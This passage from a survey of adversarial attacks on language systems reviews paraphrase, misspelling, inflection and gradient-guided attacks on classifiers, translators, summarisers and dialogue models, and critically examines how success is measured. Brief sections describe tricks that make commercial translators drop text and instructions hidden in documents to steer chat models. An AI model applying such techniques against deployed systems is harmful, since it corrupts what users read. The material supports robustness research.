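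Iyyer and colleagues tried ten templates for each sentence and counted an attack as successful if any of the paraphrases changed a correct label. They compared this with ten paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Czech and back, with no control over the grammar. Workers then labelled 100 successful examples from each method:

| Task | Method | Examples successfully attacked | Workers' labels that matched the original |
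|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Controlled paraphrase | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Film reviews | Translation and back | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Entailment | Controlled paraphrase | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Entailment | Translation and back | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Changing the grammar exposed many more errors, and most of the examples kept their label. Some of the remaining mismatches may be ordinary disagreement, since people mislabel some unaltered reviews too. Others are bad paraphrases, such as one that changed "constructed from figure to backstory" to "built from memory to backstory" in a review. In a separate test of 100 controlled paraphrases that were not selected for fooling a classifier, workers rated 62.3% as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% as not paraphrases.

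Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also generated paraphrases by translation, through Portuguese and French, but then looked for patterns that would work on many inputs. They scored a paraphrase x′ of a sentence x as

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

where P(x′|x) is the probability that translating x and back gives x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that it returns x itself. Dividing by P(x|x) makes scores comparable between sentences. Otherwise, a sentence with many good paraphrases would give each of them a low score, because they share the probability.

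If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools a system, the method generates candidate rules such as replacing "What" with "Which" everywhere or only before a noun. It discards the broader rule because that rule produces nonsense such as "Which is he doing?" It then repeatedly picks the rule that adds the most new errors, weighted by S, so that the final list has little repetition.

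On SQuAD, changing "What is" and similar openings to "What's" made BiDAF fail on 2% of the questions it had answered correctly, and doubling the question mark made it fail on 3%. Adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed BiDAF's answer from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". These failure rates are low, but neither edit changes the correct answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to judge 20 rules for each of two other tasks. On average, they accepted 17.3 of the rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of those for questions about images. Many of the review rules swapped a single common word, such as "movie" for "film", which may explain why more of them were accepted. The rejected rules included one that turned "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?"

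The accepted rules changed 14.2% of correct answers about images and 10.9% of correct sentiment labels. Rules that the same people wrote changed only about 3% on each task. The program was good at finding weaknesses but unreliable at judging meaning, so Ribeiro and colleagues had people review its rules.

### Why sentence edits are harder to automate and check

Automatic checks on word swaps are imperfect, but they take little computation and apply to almost any text. A paraphrase can change every word and the order of the clauses, so a program checking it has to compare the meanings of two whole sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that translation-based paraphrasing was inaccurate on long texts, so they limited their method to single sentences.

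Adding a sentence avoids that comparison because the original text stays intact. A checker only has to decide whether the new sentence answers the question or contradicts the correct answer. But AddSent needs a question on which to base a suitable distractor, and a film review has none. Adding "The acting was terrible" to a favourable review may also change the correct label. The full process is expensive, so Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on unrepaired sentences.

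Language models can now write distracting sentences, but people still have to check them. To find such sentences, Rajeev and colleagues had GPT-4o revise mathematics problems and used an automatic check to reject revisions that changed the meaning. They examined the revised problems that DeepSeek R1 had answered wrongly and found that only 60% were consistent with the originals. As with TextFooler, searching for failures favours edits that change the meaning.

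## Attacks on machine translation

Most attacks on text generators target machine translation. In an early example, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) misspelt the source text by fixed rules, without searching for failures or using any system's scores or gradients. They measured how well three neural systems translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Of the three, char2char reads and writes single characters, Nematus works with fragments of words, and charCNN builds a representation of each source word from its characters.

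### Typos, scrambled words and human errors

Belinkov and Bisk made artificial noise in four ways. They swapped two neighbouring letters inside a word ("nosie" for "noise"), scrambled all but the first and last letters ("nisoe"), scrambled the whole word ("iones"), or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's revision histories in French and German and from the writing of people learning German and Czech. Wherever a word in the talks had a recorded misspelling, they put the misspelling in its place, which altered 40% to 51% of the words in the test sets. These are the BLEU scores of systems trained only on clean text:

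| Source language and system | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Keyboard slips | Fully scrambled | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 10.2 |
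| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 11.4 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 11.9 |

Natural errors did less damage than artificial ones, but they also affected fewer words. The artificial noise changed every word, or every word of at least four letters, so the table does not show that a typical human error is easier to translate than a random one.

A native German speaker correctly translated a scrambled German passage about reading scrambled words, while the translation from the model char2char began "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features".

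Correcting the spelling before translation helped only in part. Natural errors cut Google Translate's score on the German talks from 38.7 to 18.6. Running Google's spelling checker and accepting its first suggestion for every detected mistake raised the score to 25.0. In French, the checker raised the score from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 for the original text. In Czech, it lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, because it often offered a long list of possible word forms and the first was not reliably right.

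### What training on noise repaired

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text. The German results show how narrow the benefit was:

| Training text | Unaltered | Fully scrambled | Keyboard slips | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Fully scrambled | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
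| Mixture of all three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of noise repaired nearly all the damage from that kind but almost none from the others. Training on a mixture of all three protected against them all but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

Belinkov and Bisk used the same list of natural German errors for training and testing, and it had misspellings for only 1,344 words, about 2.5 each. The system's improvement on natural errors may therefore come from learning those particular misspellings rather than learning to handle human error in general.

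Artificial noise did not prepare the system for natural errors because the two have little in common. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% left out letters. None of the four rules produces either kind of error. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports more success with a mixture of noise that also inserted letters. Training on this mixture recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors, but made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of noisy Reddit comments.

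### Removing or replacing a chosen word

Random noise can ruin a translation, but it doesn't let an attacker control what the ruined translation contains. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, gained this control with the system's gradients. They attacked a charCNN-type system using HotFlip's gradient score and its ban on edits that produce a word in the vocabulary. Without the ban, the attack could change "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), and a translation that mentioned nudity would then be correct.

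The score ranks edits by their estimated effect on a loss J, so a different loss gives the attack a different aim:

| Aim | What the attack does |
|---|---|
| Cause any error | Maximises J(x′, y), the loss on the whole correct translation y |
| Remove the word t | Maximises J(x′, t), the loss on t alone |
| Replace t with the word u | Minimises J(x′, u), the loss on u |

Here x′ is the edited source. Minimising J(x′, u) pushes the system towards writing u.

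In one example, the German source introduces Bob Childs as a "Geigenbauer und Psychotherapeut", a violin maker and psychotherapist. The system's original translation, "he's a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist", was already poor. The attack replaced one letter of "Psychotherapeut", swapped two and inserted another, giving "Psy6hothearpeiut". The translation then became "he's a brick maker and a psychopath".

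To count as a success, an attack had to leave the rest of the translation mostly intact. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_perfect) ≥ α

T is the original translation, T_adv is the translation after the attack, and T_perfect is T with only the chosen word removed or replaced. The threshold α sets how much damage to the rest of the translation is acceptable. When the attack changed "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin", "a safe feminist" became "a safe ruin" and the rest of the translation stayed the same, so the ratio was 1.00.

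The three aims differed greatly in difficulty. Causing any error at all was so easy that gradients hardly helped. One edit to every word lowered the German system's BLEU score from 31.8 to 6.8 when the edits were random and to 5.5 when gradients guided them. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers when the system is this brittle.

Gradients were much more useful for removing a word from the translation. For German source sentences, successful attacks took an average of 1.9 character edits with gradients and 6.5 without. Including failed attempts, the attack used about 1,900 queries per sentence with gradients and 7,800 without.

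Replacing a word with a chosen one was harder still. Even when the target was the system's second most likely word, the success rate stayed below about 50% in all three languages. For the hundredth most likely word, it was less than a tenth of that. These rates are not directly comparable with the fall in BLEU from untargeted attacks, because that fall does not show how many sentences the attack succeeded on.

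Some of the attack's successes are doubtful. In one, it changed the translation from "competition between states" to "throwaway planet between states" by replacing "Wettbewerb" ("competition") with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could recover the original word from that string, so the new output is not clearly a mistranslation.

Training on noise was also a weak defence against attacks that use the model's gradients. On German, a system trained on Belinkov and Bisk's noise mixture scored 6.1 under the gradient attack, barely above the 5.5 of an ordinary system, although its test was harder because its source text already contained noise. Training on gradient-guided edits raised the score to 26.5 without reducing performance on clean text.

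### Changing only the inflections

Misspellings are easy to notice, and a spelling checker can correct some of them. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presents Morpheus, an attack that avoids misspellings and changes only inflections, the word forms that mark features such as tense and number. Tan and colleagues wanted to know how systems handle English from second-language and dialect speakers, whose inflections often differ from those of Standard English.

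Morpheus goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence. For each, it tries every inflected form with the same part of speech and keeps the one that most harms the translation. It needs no gradients, and the search is short because few English words have more than four or five forms. If the first pass does not reduce the translation's score to zero, Morpheus makes a second pass from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

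On 3,003 English sentences translated into French, the BLEU scores were:

| System | Unaltered | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (ConvS2S) | 40.8 | 27.7 | 17.3 |
| Transformer-big | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

Transformer-big correctly translated a news sentence reporting an Israeli air strike in Syria. After Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in that sentence, the model produced a translation about former French president Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of Congo.

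Tan and colleagues had online workers judge 130 altered sentences that had each lowered BLEU by more than 15 points. The workers thought a person could have written roughly 96% of them, and rated about 94% at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original. For native speakers of American English, the figures were 91% and 89%.

Further training on randomly inflected sentences raised Transformer-big's score under a new Morpheus attack to 31.4 but lowered its score on clean text to 39.8. Tan and colleagues weighted the random choices towards inflections that had caused failures, which was much faster than running Morpheus on the whole training set.

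The Sarkozy translation is plainly wrong, but BLEU can also fall when a translation is right. When Morpheus changes "struck" to "strikes", a faithful translation uses the present tense, but the human reference is still in the past tense. The drop in BLEU under Morpheus therefore reflects both real mistakes and correct translations of the changed source.

### When a changed translation is correct

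This problem affects every untargeted attack on translation. If an edit changes the meaning of the source, the translation should change too, so a correct translation will score badly against the old reference. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) gave a formula for the criterion that an attack should destroy the translation's meaning while preserving the source's.

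Let x be the original source, x′ the edited source and y the human reference. The system translates x as z and x′ as z′. With a similarity score s between 0 and 1, the damage to the translation is

d = (s(y, z) − s(y, z′)) / s(y, z)

or 0 if the translation did not get worse. A drop in similarity from 0.50 to 0.08, for instance, gives d = 0.84. The attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1

which is the same as d > 1 − s(x, x′). In words, the translation must lose a larger share of its similarity than the source did.

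In an example from Michel and colleagues, the French source means roughly "They reinvest it directly by bringing more lawsuits". The attack misspelt three words, including "directement", which became "dierctement". The altered source had a similarity of 0.81 to the original. The translation changed from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus", which gives d = 0.84. The two scores add up to 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded.

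The example of a failed attack is less convincing. "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The source similarity was only 0.54 because two misspellings make up much of a short sentence, and the damage was 0 because the new translation scored no worse than the old one. By human standards, the attack probably worked, since most French readers would still recognise "Jiullet" as "Juillet" and the new translation has lost the month.

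The criterion is therefore only as good as the score behind it. Michel and colleagues compared three automatic scores with human ratings of similarity, on a scale from 0 to 5. People rated 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English translations and references. Unlike BLEU, METEOR recognises synonyms and related word forms. The third score, chrF, compares sequences of characters:

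chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of character sequences in one text that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the text. The formula gives more weight to R, so omissions cost more than additions. Because it looks inside words, chrF gives partial credit for a misspelling or a different inflection. These are the correlations with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

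| Sentences compared | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, original and edited source | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English, reference and translation | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best in both languages, although its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even its agreement with people was moderate, and on French sentences with swapped letters the correlation was only 0.383. An average over many sentences can still be informative, but chrF is a weak judge of any single attack.

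Using chrF, Michel and colleagues compared three ways of changing up to three words in a sentence. The first allowed any replacement word. The second allowed only the ten nearest neighbours in the system's own embeddings, and the third allowed only swapped or repeated letters. Against a word-level recurrent network translating from French, the averages were:

| Permitted change | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
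|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Neighbouring word | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspelling | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translations most, but it damaged the source just as much. Replacing words with their neighbours preserved the source only slightly better. It turned "Pourquoi faire cela?" ("Why do this?") into "interrogez faire cela?" ("interrogate do this?"), for example. Misspellings were the only changes whose average sum was consistently above 1 across languages and systems. chrF may favour misspellings because it counts shared letters, and for Czech and German the neighbouring words scored higher than misspellings on METEOR for similarity to the source.

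The distinction also matters for defence. Training only on misspelt sentences reduced the damage from misspellings in French from 23.6% to 15.7% and left quality on clean text almost unchanged. Training only on unrestricted edits increased the damage to 25.7% and lowered quality on clean text, probably because the system learned to give the original translation even when the edit had changed the source's meaning.

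### Attacking commercial translators

Companies do not publish the parameters of their translation systems, so Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, built substitute models to attack. They sent English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations and trained the substitutes to reproduce them. The substitutes scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on a standard news test, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.

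They then used gradients to craft attacks on the copies and tried those attacks on the real services. This method caused Google's system to produce the mistranslated temperature described earlier. In a broader test on 200 sentences, they picked a word in each translation that had an antonym and tried to make the system output the antonym instead. The attack was not allowed to insert the antonym's English equivalent into the source.

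| Service | Success on the copy | Share of those that also worked on the service | Overall success on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

The last column multiplies the other two. A success rate of 10% to 19% is substantial for an attacker who wants one particular wrong word and can see only the service's translations. But Wallace and colleagues counted every flip as a success and did not measure whether the edited source kept its meaning, so some flips may be legitimate translations of a changed source.

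Two other attacks avoid most of that doubt because they leave the original sentence intact and add a fixed phrase. Adding "Siehe" (German for "see") seven times to an English sentence made Systran's translation almost unrelated to its translation of the original, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between the two. Adding seven random word fragments instead left the score at about 60. Another phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test cases, including one where the missing text was "the secret code is HX532".

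These results date from April 2020. Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all three companies, and the services have changed since.

### Fluent replacements

Later attacks try to make the edited source read naturally. TransFool, by Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, looks for the replacement words that minimise

L = L_adv + 20 L_sim + 1.8 L_LM

L_adv is low when the system gives the correct translation a low probability. L_sim is low when the new words have embeddings close to those of the originals, and L_LM is low when a language model finds the sentence fluent. At each step, the attack shifts all the embeddings along the gradient and replaces each with the nearest real word or word fragment. Most embeddings map back to their original words, so only a few words change. The attack repeats this until BLEU falls to 40% of its original value or it has made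 500 attempts.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it cut a translation's BLEU score by more than half. Against Marian, a family of openly available translation models, they compared TransFool with the neighbouring-word attack of Michel and colleagues and an adapted version of Seq2Sick:

| Translation from English into | TransFool | Neighbouring words | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
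| French | 69.4% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| German | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% |
| Chinese | 73.8% | 31.1% | 28.8% |

TransFool's sentences were also closer to the originals on an automatic measure of similarity, scoring 0.84 to 0.88, but that measure misses important changes. In the paper's example, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence about a state enlisting 5,000 drivers. The French translation wrongly left out that the state was "the most eager", but "Québec" was correct.

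Correct changes like that one can account for much of a fall in BLEU. TransFool changed about 14% of the word fragments in the English-to-French test, or roughly three in a sentence of 20. Suppose a 20-word translation matches its reference exactly, and the attack changes the meaning of three well-separated words. A perfect translation of the new sentence would match the reference on 17 of 20 single words, 13 of 19 pairs, 9 of 18 triples and 5 of 17 sequences of four, which gives a BLEU score of 54. The attack would nearly count as a success even though the system made no mistake.

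The same doubt applies to TransFool's result on transfer between languages. Sadrizadeh and colleagues built sentences using an English-to-German model and queried an English-to-French model to decide when to stop. The sentences succeeded against the French model 60.5% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that translation models share weaknesses across languages. But if an edit changes the meaning of an English sentence, the correct translation changes in every language, so the attack would transfer even without a shared weakness.

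### Recent services and large language models

A more recent test covers the translation services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, treat translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels. Their attack, TDOA, collects a system's outputs for 50 texts and sorts the texts into three groups by the meaning of each text and its output. It trains a classifier to predict the group, then swaps in synonyms that push a new text towards the group farthest from it. The attacker needs only one query to test the result on the real service. The table gives the relative fall in BLEU, first for translation from English into French and then into Chinese:

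| Attack | Google | Alibaba | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, one query | 23% / 41% | 41% / 57% | 40% / 57% |
| TransFool | 21% / 41% | 24% / 57% | 23% / 54% |
| Morpheus | 15% / 30% | 14% / 45% | 13% / 42% |

Morpheus lowered the French scores by 13% to 15%, but it had cut the older research systems' scores by more than half. The test sentences differed, so this is only weak evidence that translators have become more robust to unusual inflections.

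TDOA's results need particular caution because the method doesn't check whether a translation is wrong while choosing its edits, and by design it moves a text towards a group with a different meaning. Similarity limits restrain this shift, but a synonym that brings a text closer to another group may well have changed its meaning.

Little published work tests whether edits to a source text cause large language models to mistranslate it. Wang and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only as classifiers. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) tests translation by language models in ten language pairs, but it corrupts the supporting information that the models retrieve, for example by replacing a correct meaning with its opposite. Errors caused by a false definition are different from errors caused by a typo in the source text. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) alters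 texts to make them harder to translate, but a harder text can have a different correct translation.

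## Attacks on summaries and dialogue

A good summary or reply can take even more forms than a good translation, so an attacker has to decide what counts as a failure. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) chose two goals that a program can check. They tried to make the output either differ from the original output at every word position or contain chosen keywords, such as "police" and "arrest", in any position. They attacked recurrent networks that condense a news sentence into a headline, and a similar network that translates English into German.

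### How Seq2Sick works

Seq2Sick is a white-box attack. At each position t in the output, the model computes a score zₜ for every word in its vocabulary, and high-scoring words are the likeliest to appear. To change every word, the attack minimises

L = Σₜ max(−ε, zₜ(sₜ) − zₜ(best other word))

where sₜ is the original word at position t and ε is a safety margin. Suppose "floods" scores 5.0 at the first position and the next best word, "rain", scores 4.2. The term for that position is 0.8. If an edit changes the scores to 4.1 and 4.6, the difference becomes −0.5 and "rain" takes the lead. With a margin of 0.3, the term stops at −0.3, so the attack gains nothing by pushing further there and works on the other positions. A loss that flattens out in this way is called a hinge loss.

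For keywords, the subtraction runs the other way:

L = Σₖ minₜ max(−ε, zₜ(best other word) − zₜ(k))

Here k is a keyword, and the minimum selects the position where k is closest to having the top score. The trouble is that two keywords may be closest at the same position. These invented numbers show how far each falls short of the best word:

| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
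| police | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| arrest | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Only one word can appear at position 2. Once "police" has the top score there, a mask sets that position's value to infinity for the remaining keywords, and the attack tries to place "arrest" at position 3 instead.

Two penalties limit the edits. If xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th source word and δᵢ is the shift that the attack applies to it, the attack minimises

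L + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

where w ranges over the embeddings of real words. The λ₁ term, known as group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small. Attacks on images often penalise the square of the shift, but a shift of 0.1 then costs only 0.01, so the attack would move nearly every word a little. Without the square, even a small shift has a noticeable cost, and words that contribute little to the attack stay where they are. The λ₂ term keeps shifted embeddings close to real words.

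The attack also replaces each shifted embedding with the nearest real word at every step. When Cheng and colleagues instead converted the embeddings to words only at the end of the search, all 100 of their attempts to insert keywords failed.

### Results and the comparison with classifiers

The summarisation results below are for Gigaword, a collection of news text. The keywords were random words from the output vocabulary, excluding very common ones.

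| Goal | Success, summaries | Words changed | Success, translations | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

An attack that inserted three keywords changed about 29% of the words in the Gigaword sources, which average 30 words, but 46% in the translation sources, because those average only 11.5 words.

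Cheng and colleagues concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than classifiers, by which they meant image classifiers, because text cannot change by imperceptible amounts and the number of possible outputs is almost infinite. The first reason applies equally to text classifiers, so it cannot explain any difference between them and text generators. The second matters only if the attacker wants one exact output. Cheng and colleagues considered it trivial just to change the output, which easily reached a 100% success rate, and they could nearly always make the output include a single chosen keyword.

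### Does a different summary show a fault?

The non-overlap goal compares outputs position by position, so a summary can meet it by shifting its words to different positions. Adding "the" to the start of "army returns to barracks" changes the word at every position without changing the meaning. One successful Seq2Sick attack changed "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which repeats three of the original words.

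An attack can change a summary completely and still leave it correct. In another example, the source reports that Slobodan Milosevic "has ordered most units of his army back to their barracks" and could escape a NATO attack. After Seq2Sick replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", the summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The altered source still supports the new summary, and its statement about the order no longer makes sense.

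The keyword examples have a different problem, which is that the attack put the keyword's meaning into the source text. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The new summary began "north police arrest fourth winter". Both the altered source and the summary are nonsense, but "police arrest" is a fair paraphrase of "detectives is apprehended". Similarly, to get "Hund" (German for "dog") into a translation, the attack put "dog" in the English sentence.

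Cheng and colleagues argued that the edits preserved meaning, citing a sentiment classifier that gave a different label to only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences. This is a weak test because an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment. For example, a sentence about hunger stays negative when an edit adds detectives to it. They also did not check whether the output lost more of its meaning than the source did, a check that Michel and colleagues later required.

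TextAttack includes a black-box version of Seq2Sick that swaps words for their neighbours in an embedding space. This should make the edits less extreme, but the goal is still to make the model's output not overlap with its original output.

### Comparing summaries with a reference

Later attacks on summaries mostly measure the fall in ROUGE, a family of scores for overlap with a human-written summary. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

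ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in summary + words in reference)

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) uses ROUGE to test SummAttacker, an attack that looks for the source word that most influences the summary. A language model suggests replacements, and the attack uses the gradient to choose among them. Changing one word per Gigaword text lowered one leading system's ROUGE-1 score by 4.0 points on the usual 100-point scale.

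Some attacks do make the summary wrong. One attack replaced "government" with "party" in a sentence about Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies. In the resulting summary, Obama, a Democrat, urged voters to back the policies of the "gop", the Republican Party. "Party" is a poor synonym for "government", but the summary is wrong for either version of the sentence.

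Other attacks lower the score without making the summary false. In a report that the Philippine president, Fidel Ramos, might need heart surgery, SummAttacker replaced "spokesman" with "spokesperson". The summary changed from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Both summaries are true, but ROUGE-1 fell from 92 to 67 because the reference, "philippine president hospitalized may need heart surgery", contains "philippine president" and not "ramos".

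Paraphrasing the source affects the scores similarly. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) reworded the sentences that contributed most to the reference summary, without searching for rewordings that caused failures. On CNN news articles, ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, fell by 21% to 32% for four language models. BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, fell by less than 1% for three of the four. Much of the fall in ROUGE may therefore reflect new wording rather than lost content. On another set of news articles, GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score rose by 16%.

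Chat models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different summaries. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, had a Llama model summarise the same unedited article 100 times with the same prompt, and the BERTScores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Comparing one summary from before an edit with one from after it therefore reveals little about the edit's effect.

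### Pushing a sentence out of the summary

An attacker may want a summary to leave something out. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, imagine someone who plants a false story and wants to keep it out of the summaries that fact-checkers read. Summarisers tend to favour the opening sentences of the first document, so Thota and Nilizadeh edited those sentences and counted how often they still appeared in the summary. These are the percentages for sets of related news articles:

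| Edit | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Letters deleted | 17.4 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Synonyms | 36.2 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Words replaced with visual look-alikes | 16.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
| First document moved to the end | 10.9 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

Typing errors and synonyms had a large effect on BART, a smaller summarisation model, but hardly affected the three chat models. Moving a document to a different position affected them all. That edit changes none of the content, so the result is good evidence that position strongly influences what these models include. It is weaker evidence that the summaries are bad, because a summary can omit the opening sentence of one article and still cover the story well.

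### Edits that should change a reply and edits that should not

Dialogue has the same problem more severely, since two good replies to a question may have nothing in common. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, dealt with it by deciding in advance whether each edit should change the model's reply. "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases and small grammatical errors, keep the meaning, so a good reply should stay much the same. "Should-Change" edits reverse the meaning, for example by turning "You need to install Ubuntu" into "You need to uninstall Ubuntu", so repeating the old reply is an error.

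They tested models trained on a million technical support conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Their main score was an F1 for technical verbs such as "install", comparing the model's reply with the one a person had actually given. They also measured how similar the model's replies were before and after the edit, on a scale where 1 means the same. The results for one model, VHRED, were:

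| Edit | Should the reply change? | F1 for technical verbs | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.94 | – |
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 0.71 |
| Common words dropped | No | 5.49 | 0.50 |
| Words and phrases paraphrased | No | 5.38 | 0.58 |
| Whole utterances paraphrased | No | 4.25 | 0.40 |
| Grammatical errors added | No | 5.60 | 0.58 |
| Negation added | Yes | 6.06 | 0.69 |
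| Antonyms substituted | Yes | 5.85 | 0.66 |

Neither Should-Change edit made a significant difference to F1, which Niu and Bansal took as a sign that the model ignored the change in meaning. The F1 scores are weak evidence for this, because the model scored only about 6 out of 100 even without edits. The similarity scores are more informative, because they show that replies changed after a negation, but less than after a harmless paraphrase. The size of the change therefore had little to do with meaning.

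Training on all five Should-Not-Change edits together raised F1 on unaltered conversations to 6.74. In a blind comparison, people preferred the retrained model's replies 49% of the time and the original's 28%. Should-Change edits need a different kind of training, because the old reply is now an example of what not to say. Niu and Bansal added the penalty

max(0, M + log P(t|a) − log P(t|s))

where t is the human reply, s is the original conversation, a is the edited one and M is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the reply is sufficiently less probable after the edited conversation than after the original. Training on negations lowered F1 on negated conversations from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended. That shows that the replies had moved away from the old answer, though not that they suited the new question.

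Success was easier to measure in a second task, in which two bots, each with a private list, exchanged messages to find the one entry their lists shared. They succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% when Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of listed items with random words. The bots were evidently using only those names. Even with entirely random messages they succeeded 82% of the time, because each could also guess entries directly and see the other's guesses.

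### Aiming for a particular output

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that there is "no unique appropriate response" in dialogue, so some attackers look for inputs that produce a response they have chosen, which does not require a general definition of a bad reply. *Say What I Want* (2019) describes a black-box attack of this kind. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022) uses natural-looking messages to provoke toxic replies, and describes existing work on attacking language generation as "relatively thin".

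The same approach works for summaries. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) hides instructions in a document, for instance to make a chat model call the document outdated. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) counts an attack as successful if an AI-written overview of search results cites the page the attacker altered. These goals are easy to check, but the cited page may still be relevant, so a citation alone does not prove that the overview is bad.

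### Radiology reports with altered facts

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) applied the Should-Change idea to summaries. They altered the conclusions of 300 scan reports and had six language models explain them in plain language. In one example, they changed "Mild gallbladder wall thickening, with no evidence of cholecystitis" by replacing "mild" with "severe" and "no evidence" with "cannot exclude". A correct summary of the altered report should say that the thickening is severe and that inflammation is possible.

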